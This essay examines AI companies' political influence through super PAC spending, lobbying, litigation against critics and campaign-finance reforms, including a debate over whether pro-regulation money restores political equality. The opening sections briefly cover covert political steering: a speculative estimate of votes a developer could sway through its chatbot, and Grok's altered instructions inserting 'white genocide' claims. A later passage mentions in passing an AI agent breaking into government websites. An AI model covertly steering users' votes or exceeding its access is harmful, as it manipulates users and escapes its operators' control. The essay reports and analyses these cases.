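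Even a small effect on votes could be useful to a developer with many users. Suppose a state has four million voters, a quarter of them regularly use one chatbot, and half of those users disagree with its maker about a ballot measure. A one-point shift among them would change 5,000 votes. Winning that many votes through advertising would cost about $1 million, at the earlier estimate of about $200 a vote for Senate races. That seems a poor reason to risk the trust of a million users, but the company could do the same in every state at almost no extra cost, and the effort probably wouldn't appear in any campaign finance report. The one-point figure is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero.

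There is no good evidence that any developer has secretly used its chatbot to win an election or defeat a bill. The closest case is that of xAI's chatbot, Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, but did not name the person. Musk had made similar claims himself, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change. The episode shows that one person with access can change what a chatbot tells millions of people, and that users quickly notice a clumsy attempt.

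Owners of newspapers and television channels have long been able to influence voters through their products. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns where cable companies had introduced it by 2000. But Fox's viewers all saw the same broadcasts and could judge its politics for themselves, whereas a chatbot talks to each user in private. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch a developer steering users by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes in the answers. This would work less well if the chatbot steered only certain users. A company that can influence politics through private conversations is new, though nobody has shown that the method works well.

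### Governments as customers

Governments buy AI models for military and security work, and developers want both the contracts and favourable rules. The arms industry has had this relationship with governments for much longer. Banks are in a similar position, since a government that regulates a large bank may also have to rescue it.

The dependence also gives governments power over companies. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. OpenAI announced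 its own agreement with the department within about a day after talks with Anthropic broke down, so the government did not depend on a single supplier.

It is hard to say which side had the stronger democratic claim. Anthropic's conditions amounted to a policy on surveillance and weapons that no voter had approved. But the administration was accountable to voters only in a general sense, and it punished a company for refusing terms that Congress had never debated. A company exposed to this kind of pressure has good reason to lobby in self-defence, so some of the growth in Anthropic's lobbying may reflect its vulnerability more than its power.

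The ban on super PAC gifts from federal contractors does not cover their executives. An AI company with defence contracts can therefore stay out of federal elections while its president donates millions to super PACs. Shipbuilders with federal contracts can use the same loophole.

Stanciuc reports that after the Medicare breach, OpenAI offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund. It also promised to set up a taskforce of local experts, none of them its employees, to propose better rules for reporting such incidents. Both offers could be useful, but they mean that the company whose agent broke into government websites will help defend those websites and will choose the people who advise on its own reporting duties. Australia has its own review under way, so it does not have to rely on OpenAI's taskforce.

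### Legal pressure on critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group campaigning for SB 53 in California. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home and that OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics, because he was suing the company over its plan to restructure and Encode had filed a brief in the case that took his side on the restructuring. Encode denied any connection with Musk. The explanation accounts for the questions about money, since a company may reasonably want to know whether its opponent in court is paying for a public campaign against it. It is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI asked about SB 53, which had little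 to do with Musk's lawsuit.

Other industries have used similar tactics. In the early 1990s the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds subpoenaed the records of Paul Fischer, a doctor who had found that young children recognised its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel. The records it demanded included the names of the children in his study. Such tactics matter for political equality because they make it harder to oppose a company. Olson argued that groups defending the public are hard to form, and legal work can exhaust a group with a handful of staff much more easily than the company it criticises. OpenAI's subpoenas didn't stop SB 53 from becoming law, though they may have made some groups more cautious.

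### Why AI may be an ordinary lobby

AI super PACs' spending on congressional races came to less than 1 per cent of the projected cost of the 2026 federal elections, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend far less on lobbying than American utilities. These modest totals are somewhat reassuring, but they reflect what the companies have chosen to spend so far. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and could outspend most lobbies if they thought it worthwhile.

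Legislators also need developers' expertise, perhaps more than they need that of companies that make solvents, because few people outside the AI companies have trained a large model. Governments can reduce this dependence by employing their own experts. Several members of the team that ran the British persuasion experiments worked for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Australia included its own AI Safety Institute in its review of the Medicare breach.

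Voters have been a stronger check on AI than on many industries. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports on the three-state survey by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that campaigns against the industry. A quarter of likely voters in that survey said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres. People tend to overstate such intentions, but local votes on data centres point the same way. Public anger is less help on technical questions, such as how many days a developer should have to report an incident, because few voters will ask candidates about them.

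Critics of AI regulation argue that strict rules could benefit the largest developers. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Rivals nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising would help the best-known brand keep its lead.

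Compliance costs can also protect incumbents. An outside audit costing $5 million a year would barely affect a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $25 million. The concern is reasonable, but its force depends on the rule. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, so it gives start-ups a modest advantage, whereas requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would put them at a disadvantage. Having to follow 50 different state laws would also be hardest on small companies, which supports a single national standard but does not show that the standard should be weak. An incident report costs little to write, so concern about protecting incumbents gives almost no reason to oppose the kind of rule under which Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner.

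## Does money from an AI developer that favours regulation restore the balance?

Offsetting spending is political spending by one wealthy interest meant to cancel that of another. The case for it is that the other side will spend anyway. American courts have ruled out most limits, so a company that favours regulation can't stop its rivals from funding opposition to it, but can fund support for it. If most citizens also favour regulation, the company's money should bring policy closer to what they want.

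Climate campaigners make a similar argument. InfluenceMap's *Responsible Climate Lobbying* (2025) urges companies to lobby for policies that would help them cut emissions, because companies tied to fossil fuels use their influence to delay and weaken such policies. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* gives the argument some support. It studied six European climate issues, using surveys of lobbyists, opinion polls and 737 media statements, and found that interest groups were more likely to get their way if they had more money, and also if the public agreed with them. A popular cause without money may therefore gain from a rich ally. But the study covered only six issues, and on the 98 Washington issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, the richer side won only about half the time.

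### Anthropic's gifts

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit that leads the network opposing Leading the Future. Anthropic (2026) explained the gift by citing the "vast resources" on the other side and a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The company wanted the group to promote transparency rules, tighter controls on chip exports, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

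A second $20 million followed on 21 July. By then Anthropic (2026) thought transparency was no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies and, as a last resort, block models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

The July announcement says that Public First Action cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The February announcement did not mention this condition, and news reports such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) took the money to be for election campaigns. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic revealed the restriction in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.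 Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned only federal elections then.

Anthropic's money therefore could not directly offset Leading the Future's election adverts, but the law allows something similar. Public First Action ran adverts saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer explains that such adverts may not count as political activity, because they don't tell anyone how to vote.

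Transformer argues that the misunderstanding made Public First look like a credible counterweight, which could attract donors and reassure politicians who were afraid of Leading the Future. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a group can influence candidates without spending its money, so Public First may have gained influence from funds it was not allowed to spend. Nobody has measured the effect.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and five other employees gave it more than $2 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The company also set up an ordinary corporate PAC, which will give employees' contributions to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). By the end of June, Public First Action claimed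 to have raised more than $80 million, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports. Anthropic had given only $20 million of that, and the group does not have to name the other donors.

### Two companies and 1,000 citizens

Garcia-Gibson (2024), in *Influence match*, argues that supportive lobbying is open to the same objection as obstructive lobbying. In his example, some corporations use their disproportionate power to obstruct climate policy, which violates most people's claims to equal political influence, and others respond by using theirs to support the policy. He argues that in many cases the supportive lobbying does not cancel out the obstruction, and that even when it makes influence more equal, it still violates people's claims. He reaches the same conclusion when the lobbying helps make policy equally likely to match everyone's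 preferences, and when it helps enforce the claims of people inside the supportive company.

Suppose 1,000 citizens each have one unit of influence, and 600 of them favour a rule on AI developers. Firm A adds 300 units against the rule, and Firm B then adds 300 for it.

| Who takes part | Units for | Units against | Result | Each citizen's share of all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 600 | 400 | Passes | 1/1,000 |
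| Citizens and Firm A | 600 | 700 | Fails | 1/1,300 |
| Citizens and both firms | 900 | 700 | Passes | 1/1,600 |

With Firm B's support, the majority wins again, but each citizen's share of influence falls further. If Firm B withdrew, the rule would fail, as would any other rule that Firm A opposed unless more than 650 citizens supported it. Firm B can therefore set terms. If it will support only a version that exempts its own products, the 600 must accept that version or go without a rule.

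The two firms' spending may cancel out on one issue but add up on another where they agree. Suppose 600 citizens want a new tax on AI companies and both firms oppose it. The tax loses by 600 units to 1,000, and it would need more than 800 supporters to pass. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry simply because it spends heavily on elections. Two rival companies can both get policymakers' attention that way.

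Firm B's spending is harder to object to if it only undoes the effect of Firm A's. Suppose Firm B's adverts refute Firm A's so well that neither changes anyone's mind. Each citizen's share is back to 1/1,000, and the majority wins however the citizens divide. Niko Kolodny's view that the wrong lies in social hierarchy still gives a reason to object, since the citizens are equal only because Firm B chooses to protect them, and it could stop at any time.

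Martin Gilens's distinction between influence and agreement is a reason to doubt that matching people's preferences is enough. The 600 get their rule because a powerful company happens to want it too. The claims of people inside Firm B don't seem to justify its spending either. If 50 of the 600 work there, Firm A has wronged them, but they have a claim to 50 units of influence, not 300, and the other 950 citizens never asked Firm B to act for them.

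Real spending rarely matches so neatly. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Alex Bores's New York primary. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of that against him, which leaves about $13.2 million from Public First in his favour. If influence rose in line with spending, the same ratio would give Firm B about 489 units to Firm A's 300, and Firm B could itself override the majority by passing a rule with only 406 supporters. Bores lost, so money doesn't convert into influence at a fixed rate, but a company that sets out to offset another can easily overshoot.

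Opposing money can also fall far short of restoring the balance. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future, the network that their company's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future more than 100 times as much. The employees' gifts still averaged about $31,000 each, more than most citizens could afford.

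### Would restraint be better?

If Firm B spent nothing, the citizens would not regain equal influence, because Firm A would still have its 300 units. The rule would also fail. Most of the 600 would surely rather have a 1/1,600 share of influence and the rule than a 1/1,300 share and no rule. Even some of the 400 might agree, if they expected a company to block something they wanted next time.

This is a good reason for Firm B to spend, but it doesn't refute Garcia-Gibson. Someone who breaks a promise to one friend in order to drive another to hospital has done the right thing and still owes the first friend an apology. Firm B's spending could likewise be the best choice available and still leave citizens with a complaint, though a weaker one than they have against Firm A, which made the choice necessary.

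The case for spending is also weaker if Firm A responds. If both firms add another 300 units, the rule still passes, but each citizen's share falls to 1/2,200. There was some escalation in 2026. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that a backlash against the super PACs opposing regulation had brought in $20 million in donations in ten days. But Brockman later decided not to give his second $25 million, so one side's spending doesn't always provoke more from the other.

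People who judge political equality by its results have less reason to object to Firm B. Ronald Dworkin's principle of equal concern can apply to what a government does as well as how it decides, and David Estlund would accept some unequal influence if it led to better laws for everyone. On these views, Firm B may have benefited citizens. Anthropic's 69 per cent poll is only partly relevant, because someone who thinks the government does too little about AI may have no opinion on chip exports, and the estate tax polls showed how misleading a single question can be. For Christiano or Kolodny, the objection to how the rule passed would remain even if the rule were more popular.

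### Is the company buying rules that suit it?

If offsetting is justified by its results, it matters whether the company wants what citizens want. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic's real aim is to control the market. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

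Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that the company doesn't want to lose control of regulation. Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing also contrasts Anthropic's opposition to California's SB 1047 with its endorsement of the much weaker SB 53. The contrast is a little unfair, because Anthropic moved to cautious support for SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, though only after legislators had weakened it.

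In February, Anthropic had answered the charge of self-interest by writing that good regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, which Lansing quotes, Anthropic warned investors that the rules it advocates could raise its costs and slow its growth relative to competitors. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so this warning deserves some weight. But companies also list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

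The answer is more convincing for some rules than for others. A government power to block dangerous models would fall directly on Anthropic, which trains some of the most powerful ones. But the July announcement also asks for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Stopping these attacks would protect Anthropic's product as well as any national interest, and tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. There may be good arguments for both policies, but Anthropic would have reason to want them even if it cared nothing about safety.

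A sincere company would meet these critics' objection but not Garcia-Gibson's, because even if it wanted nothing for itself, it would still have far more influence than the citizens it was helping.

### When offsetting is least objectionable

If a company justifies its political spending by pointing to what others spend, that justification also limits what it may do. It should disclose each gift and its conditions when it makes the gift, so that citizens know who is trying to influence their representatives. It should try to match the other side's spending without exceeding it, and support something that most citizens demonstrably want. It should also be willing to accept limits that bind every company, including itself, since they would remove its excuse for spending.

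OpenAI does not claim to be offsetting anyone, but some of these conditions are a fair test of any company's conduct.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Company gifts | Announced both gifts, but not the first one's condition until two months later | Says it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates |
| Company money in elections | Forbidden by its own condition | None, by its account |
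| Employee-funded PAC | Yes | No |
| Largest known personal gifts by leaders to AI super PACs | $1 million from Amodei | $25 million from the Brockmans |
| Call for limits on everyone's spending | None in either announcement | None in its June 2026 statement |

Anthropic disclosed more than the law required, since it could have let Public First Action keep its name secret. But for two months voters and legislators had good reason to believe that its money was available for elections.

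The doubts about OpenAI concern its influence more than its donations. OpenAI promised to be transparent if it started funding campaigns, and urged advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent. A spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. But people in AI policy believed that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had chosen one of the network's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI's June statement did not mention Lehane's part in setting up the network.

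Campaign Legal Center treats money from both camps as a single problem, because a very small group of companies, executives and investors is drowning out everyone else. That fairly describes who has influence, but it leaves out the difference between starting a spending race and responding to one. A company that wanted credit for only responding could promise to stop funding political groups once its rivals did, or fund a campaign to limit such spending. Anthropic's ban on using its donations in elections is a step in that direction, but it may not have been entirely voluntary, given the rules on government contractors.

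## Which reforms would bring political influence closer to equal?

A company's promise to limit its own political spending doesn't bind anyone else. Reforms that apply to everyone either restrict large sums of political money or give resources to people who lack them. American courts have ruled out most restrictions, so some reformers have looked for ways around the rulings.

### Redefining what companies can do

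Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 by 65 per cent to 34 on 3 November 2026, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The initiative takes away companies' power to spend money on elections. Hawaii had enacted a similar law, Act 11, in May.

Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, devised the legal theory behind both. Moore (2026), in *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

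1. A company exists only because a law creates it, and it has only the powers that the law gives it. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1819.
2. For more than a century, states have given companies almost all the powers of a person. These include the power to buy election adverts.
3. *Citizens United* concerned a nonprofit that already had this power. The Court did not decide whether a state must grant it.
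4. A state can therefore rewrite its company law and leave the power out.
5. A company that spends on elections anyway is acting outside its powers, so the act is void and there is no right for a court to protect.

Moore compares this to a court ruling that people have a right to fly by flapping their arms, which would change nothing because they cannot do it. He also applies the theory to companies from other states. Center for American Progress' *Addressing Questions Surrounding Hawaii's Bold Move To Undo Citizens United* argues that a Delaware company can operate as a company in Hawaii only because Hawaii recognises it, so Hawaii's shorter list of powers applies to it too.

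The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* gives the full text of a law that bars companies, nonprofits, trade associations, partnerships and trusts from paying to support or oppose candidates, parties or ballot measures. An organization that breaks the ban loses limited liability and its other legal privileges in Montana until it gives up a sum equal to what it spent and promises to comply. Individuals, political committees and government bodies are exempt. So are news and commentary, unless a party, candidate or political committee controls the publisher.

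Act 11 has similar exemptions. But the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) has a clause cancelling the whole act if a final court judgment limits its rule on out-of-state companies. Legislators presumably did not want to restrict Hawaiian companies' spending while mainland companies could still spend.

In *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, said that states cannot make companies give up constitutional protections in exchange for the benefits of incorporation.

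This is a strong objection. By Moore's reasoning, a state could withhold the power to criticise the governor or publish a newspaper, and say that it had restricted nobody's rights. His argument is also weakened by his own reading of *Citizens United*, which is that the Court protected the combined rights of the citizens who formed the group, not a right that belonged to the corporation. If the right belongs to the members, a change in the company's powers may not remove it. Owen Yeates, a lawyer for one of the challengers, makes much the same point in Reason's *Hawaii's end run around 'Citizens United' faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026).

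Moore can reply that the members may still spend their own money or form a political committee. But in *Citizens United* the Court held that speaking through a separate committee was not a good enough substitute for the corporation's own speech.

Supporters of the theory have won one case. In April 2026 the Montana Supreme Court (2026) overruled the state's attorney general, who had called a related proposal legally deficient. The court found that the proposal "speaks only to powers, not rights", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The court was deciding whether the proposal could go forward, not whether it complied with the First Amendment. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a Montana ban on corporate election spending that voters had passed a century earlier. The present Court will probably reject the new law too, though no court has ruled on the theory itself.

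Both laws are already in federal court. On election night, the Montana Republican Party and several conservative nonprofits sued to overturn Montana's. The party is not a corporation, but it often benefits from companies' independent spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has declined to defend the law (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and the group that proposed it has asked to defend it instead (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks it.

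The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued over Act 11 in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, followed in September (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). The national American Civil Liberties Union sided with the challengers, and one member resigned over it in *The ACLU Didn't Need To Join This Fight* (Silvert, 2026). One judge is handling both cases and had not ruled by mid-November, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by a group that supports the act. The act takes effect in July 2027. Hawaii's attorney general leaves office on 7 December, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask her nominated successor whether he will defend the act.

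Even if the laws survive, they will not affect most AI money. Moore accepts that Montana's would not stop Elon Musk from writing "a big fat check". Opponents quoted by Ballotpedia say that 300 billionaires spent more than $3 billion on elections in 2024, and that the initiative would not affect any of it. In Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii's New Law on Corporate Donations Is a Model for US States*, supporters of Act 11 also concede that it would not stop wealthy individuals from spending.

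If every state had passed such a law before 2026, Leading the Future would hardly have been affected, because four individuals gave about $75 million of the $76 million that its super PACs raised from outside. The law would have stopped Meta from spending company money on state races, and the nonprofit Public First Action from passing nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backed Alex Bores. It might therefore have hurt the main pro-regulation network more than the main anti-regulation one.

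Enforcement would be hard too. Montana can take away only the privileges it grants, so a nonprofit based in Virginia with no business in Montana would have little to lose. Federal campaign law also overrides state rules on federal elections, and a judge could decide that Initiative 194 is such a rule.

### Caps on spending and on gifts

Many democracies cap what campaigns can spend. In 2015 Brazil limited each mayoral campaign to 70 per cent of what the biggest spender in that town had spent in 2012, or about 100,000 reais, whichever was higher.

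Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (*Money and Politics*, 2022) used the formula that set Brazil's campaign spending caps to measure the caps' effect. Every town with past spending below about 143,000 reais had the same cap, and above that point the cap rose with past spending. Towns near that point were otherwise similar, so if the trend in an outcome changed suddenly there, the cap was probably the cause. Stricter caps brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money, and made incumbents less likely to be re-elected. But schools and health services did not measurably improve in the short run.

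Britain has capped candidates' spending since the 1880s. In *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) collected records for more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2019 and compared constituencies where reforms raised the cap with those where they didn't. Higher caps led to more expensive campaigns, fewer candidates and a bigger advantage for incumbents. This weakens the argument that caps protect incumbents, at least for caps at the levels Britain has used.

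Evidence from France is less favourable to spending caps. French candidates in local districts with more than 9,000 residents face a cap, and the state refunds much of their spending if they win at least 5 per cent of the vote. *The Impact of Campaign Finance Rules on Candidate Selection and Electoral Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) found that incumbents did worse in districts just above that threshold, and attributed this to the refunds rather than the caps.

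In the United States, *Buckley* rules out mandatory spending caps. Changing that would take a new majority on the Court or a constitutional amendment ratified by 38 states. Reformers have therefore tried to cap gifts to super PACs. In November 2024 about three quarters of Maine's voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on what anyone can give to a political committee for independent spending.

Supporters of Maine's law argue that a donor can bribe a politician by giving to a group that supports him. Preventing corruption is the only ground the Supreme Court accepts for limiting such donations. In Ohio, for example, the electricity company FirstEnergy and its affiliates put about $60 million into a nonprofit that secretly served Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who then pushed through a bailout worth more than $1 billion. A jury convicted him in 2023.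 But Householder controlled the nonprofit, so its spending was not really independent, and prosecutors could charge him under existing law.

Two conservative political committees challenged Maine's limit, and in July 2025 a federal judge blocked it, following the reasoning of *SpeechNow*. Maine and the measure's sponsors appealed. The Supreme Court has never ruled on limits of this kind, but its 2026 decision on party spending does not suggest it would welcome new limits.

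### When one route closes

The table shows how a national version of each state's law would have affected AI money in the 2026 election cycle.

| Money | Montana's law | Maine's $5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| $75 million from four people to Leading the Future | Allowed | $40,000 over two years |
| Nearly $10 million from Public First Action to a super PAC | Banned | $5,000 |
| Meta's gifts to state super PACs | Banned | $5,000 a year to each |
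| Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action, kept out of elections | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adverts that a billionaire buys directly | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lobbying | Allowed | Allowed |

Maine's limit would reach far more of the money. But a donor who can no longer give $25 million to a super PAC could still spend it on adverts himself, which *Buckley* protects. The limit's main benefit may be that he would have to put his own name on them, so voters would know at once who was speaking.

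*The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999) compares political money to water, which always finds somewhere to go. In 2002 Congress banned soft money, the unlimited gifts to national parties that had brought in roughly $500 million per election cycle. In 2004 independent groups raised more than $400 million for federal elections. Companies that had given soft money mostly did not donate to these groups, and rich individuals and unions supplied most of the new money. The ban reduced companies' influence through party donations, but the influence of rich individuals and unions through independent groups grew.

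Montana's law could have a similar effect. Suppose Larkfield Chemicals can no longer spend $4 million on super PACs and nonprofits. A family that owns the whole company can take a dividend of about $5.25 million, pay 23.8 per cent in federal tax and give the remaining $4 million to the same groups in its own name. If Larkfield has 100,000 shareholders instead, most of the dividend would go to people who would never spend it on politics. A ban on company spending therefore restricts widely owned companies more than those with rich founders. Much of the AI industry's political money comes from founders and investors.

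Some of the money would probably go into lobbying instead, which is harder to limit because the Constitution also protects the right to petition the government.

### Vouchers and matching funds

Public money can give other people more influence without restricting anyone's speech, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buckley* for that reason. Since 2017, Seattle has sent each registered voter four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Candidates who accept them must agree to limits on spending and private donations. A property tax pays for the programme.

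In *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding*, Griffith and Noonen (2022) compared Seattle with other cities and estimated that Seattle's campaign vouchers increased total contributions by 53 per cent and the number of donors by 350 per cent, almost entirely through people giving less than $200. The number of candidates rose by 86 per cent, and incumbents did much worse. These estimates come from one city and only a few elections.

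It is less clear that vouchers make influence more equal. Fewer than one in ten eligible residents used theirs in the early elections. Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users resembled the city's electorate more than cash donors did, but still tended to be older, whiter and better off than other residents. Chenoa Yorgason's later paper, *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, is more pessimistic. Vouchers give everyone the same $100, but people who already take part in politics are more likely to use it.

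Vouchers also do little to offset a very large donor. The $25 million that Greg Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future equals the value of 250,000 people's vouchers. In 2019 Amazon spent about $1.5 million on Seattle's council elections through a business group's political committee, which the voucher rules did not cover. Most of the candidates the group supported lost, and the size of Amazon's spending became a campaign issue. The city also lets candidates exceed their spending limit when opponents or outside groups spend heavily, so the limit restrains spending least in the most expensive races.

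Vouchers have a strong legal position. Washington's supreme court unanimously upheld Seattle's program in 2019, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the case. In 2025, Seattle's voters renewed the tax that funds the program.

Other places match small donations. New York City matches the first $250 that a resident gives to a participating mayoral candidate at eight to one, so a $250 gift is worth $2,250. A 2012 study by the Campaign Finance Institute and the Brennan Center for Justice compared donors to the city's 2009 council candidates with donors to state assembly candidates, who received no matching funds. Small donors to council candidates lived in almost 90 per cent of the city's neighbourhoods (census block groups), compared with about 30 per cent for assembly candidates.

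Matching also creates an incentive to cheat, because a candidate can collect public money ten times if one rich donor gives through ten friends. Federal prosecutors accused New York's mayor, Eric Adams, of seeking matching funds with donations like these. He denied it, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

Another objection is that public funding may help less representative candidates win. In *Public Money Talks Too* (2022), Mitchell Kilborn and Arjun Vishwanath studied states that pay nearly the whole cost of a campaign and found that publicly funded legislators represented their districts less well and were further from the political centre. Matching and vouchers may have less of this effect because candidates still have to persuade many people to give, though small donors tend to have stronger views than most voters.

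The Supreme Court has limited what public funding can do about super PACs. Arizona gave publicly funded candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups spent more, but the Court struck this down in 2011 because it discouraged those opponents and groups from spending. A city can still give every candidate a generous sum at the start, but it cannot give them more because a super PAC spends $8 million in the last month.

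### Staff and citizen groups

Legislators with little staff depend more on lobbyists. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied draft laws written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of companies and conservative state legislators. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more of these drafts. The link may not be entirely causal, since states that prefer small government also tend to spend less on their legislatures.

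More staff alone may not make influence more equal. In Hall and Deardorff's model, a lobbyist matched a senator's work on solvents hour for hour, which raised the subject's share of the senator's staff time from 10 to 18 per cent. If Congress gives her office 50 per cent more staff, she does more work on everything, but solvents still take 18 per cent of it. The share returns to 10 per cent if a public research office gives her the same help on every other subject. Public money is therefore best spent on expert help with subjects that no company pays lobbyists to work on.

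Congress once had an office of this kind. The Office of Technology Assessment advised it on science from the early 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. Its annual budget was about $22 million, or about $46 million in 2025 prices, which is less than twice what Meta alone spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Congress is legally free to revive the office. The main objection is political, since members who dislike its findings could abolish it again.

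Governments can also fund citizen groups. After the financial crisis, members of the European Parliament from several parties complained that they heard almost only from banks when they wrote financial rules, and called for a counterweight. Finance Watch opened in Brussels in 2011 with help from EU grants. Such groups address the problem Olson described, that large groups of people rarely organise when each person loses only a little. But a group that relies on officials for money may hesitate to criticise them, and taxpayers may object to funding causes they oppose. In the United States, federal rules generally forbid groups to lobby with grant money, so Congress would have to change those rules.

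### Disclosure and lobbying rules

American courts have accepted disclosure rules more readily than other restrictions. The Supreme Court upheld lobbyist registration in 1954 and disclosure rules for election spending in *Citizens United*. But federal lobbying reports still omit what a company wanted and whom it met.

Other places require more disclosure. Iowa makes lobbyists declare whether they support, oppose or are undecided on a bill. Since 2015, Ireland has required lobbyists to report three times a year which officials they contacted, on what subject and what result they wanted. If American companies had to do this, reports from Nvidia and Anthropic on "export controls" would no longer look alike, and researchers could measure the effect of lobbying far better because they would know which side each company took. It is harder to show that such rules make lawmaking fairer. They would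 cost large companies very little, but the paperwork would be a bigger burden for a small charity with one part-time lobbyist.

The European Union's Transparency Register publishes some contacts between lobbyists and officials, and in 2025 the Commission extended its rule on meetings from its top officials to about 1,500 managers. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found in *EU Transparency Register* that the register gave useful but limited information. Lobbyists could still meet many less senior staff without registering, and the rules did not cover phone calls, emails or unplanned meetings. A lobbyist can therefore deal with the junior official who drafts the text without leaving a public record.

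Cooling-off periods stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a time. US senators must wait two years and House members one. Congress tightened the rules for senior Senate staff in 2007, and *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door* (Cain and Drutman, 2014) found that fewer of those affected then registered as lobbyists. But a former official can still advise a company's lobbyists without contacting Congress. The number of registered lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 in 2007 to about 11,500 a decade later, while reported spending hardly fell. Some of those who dropped off the register probably left lobbying, and others kept doing similar work under another title. Longer bans would do more to reduce the value of connections, but they could also discourage capable people from taking public jobs.

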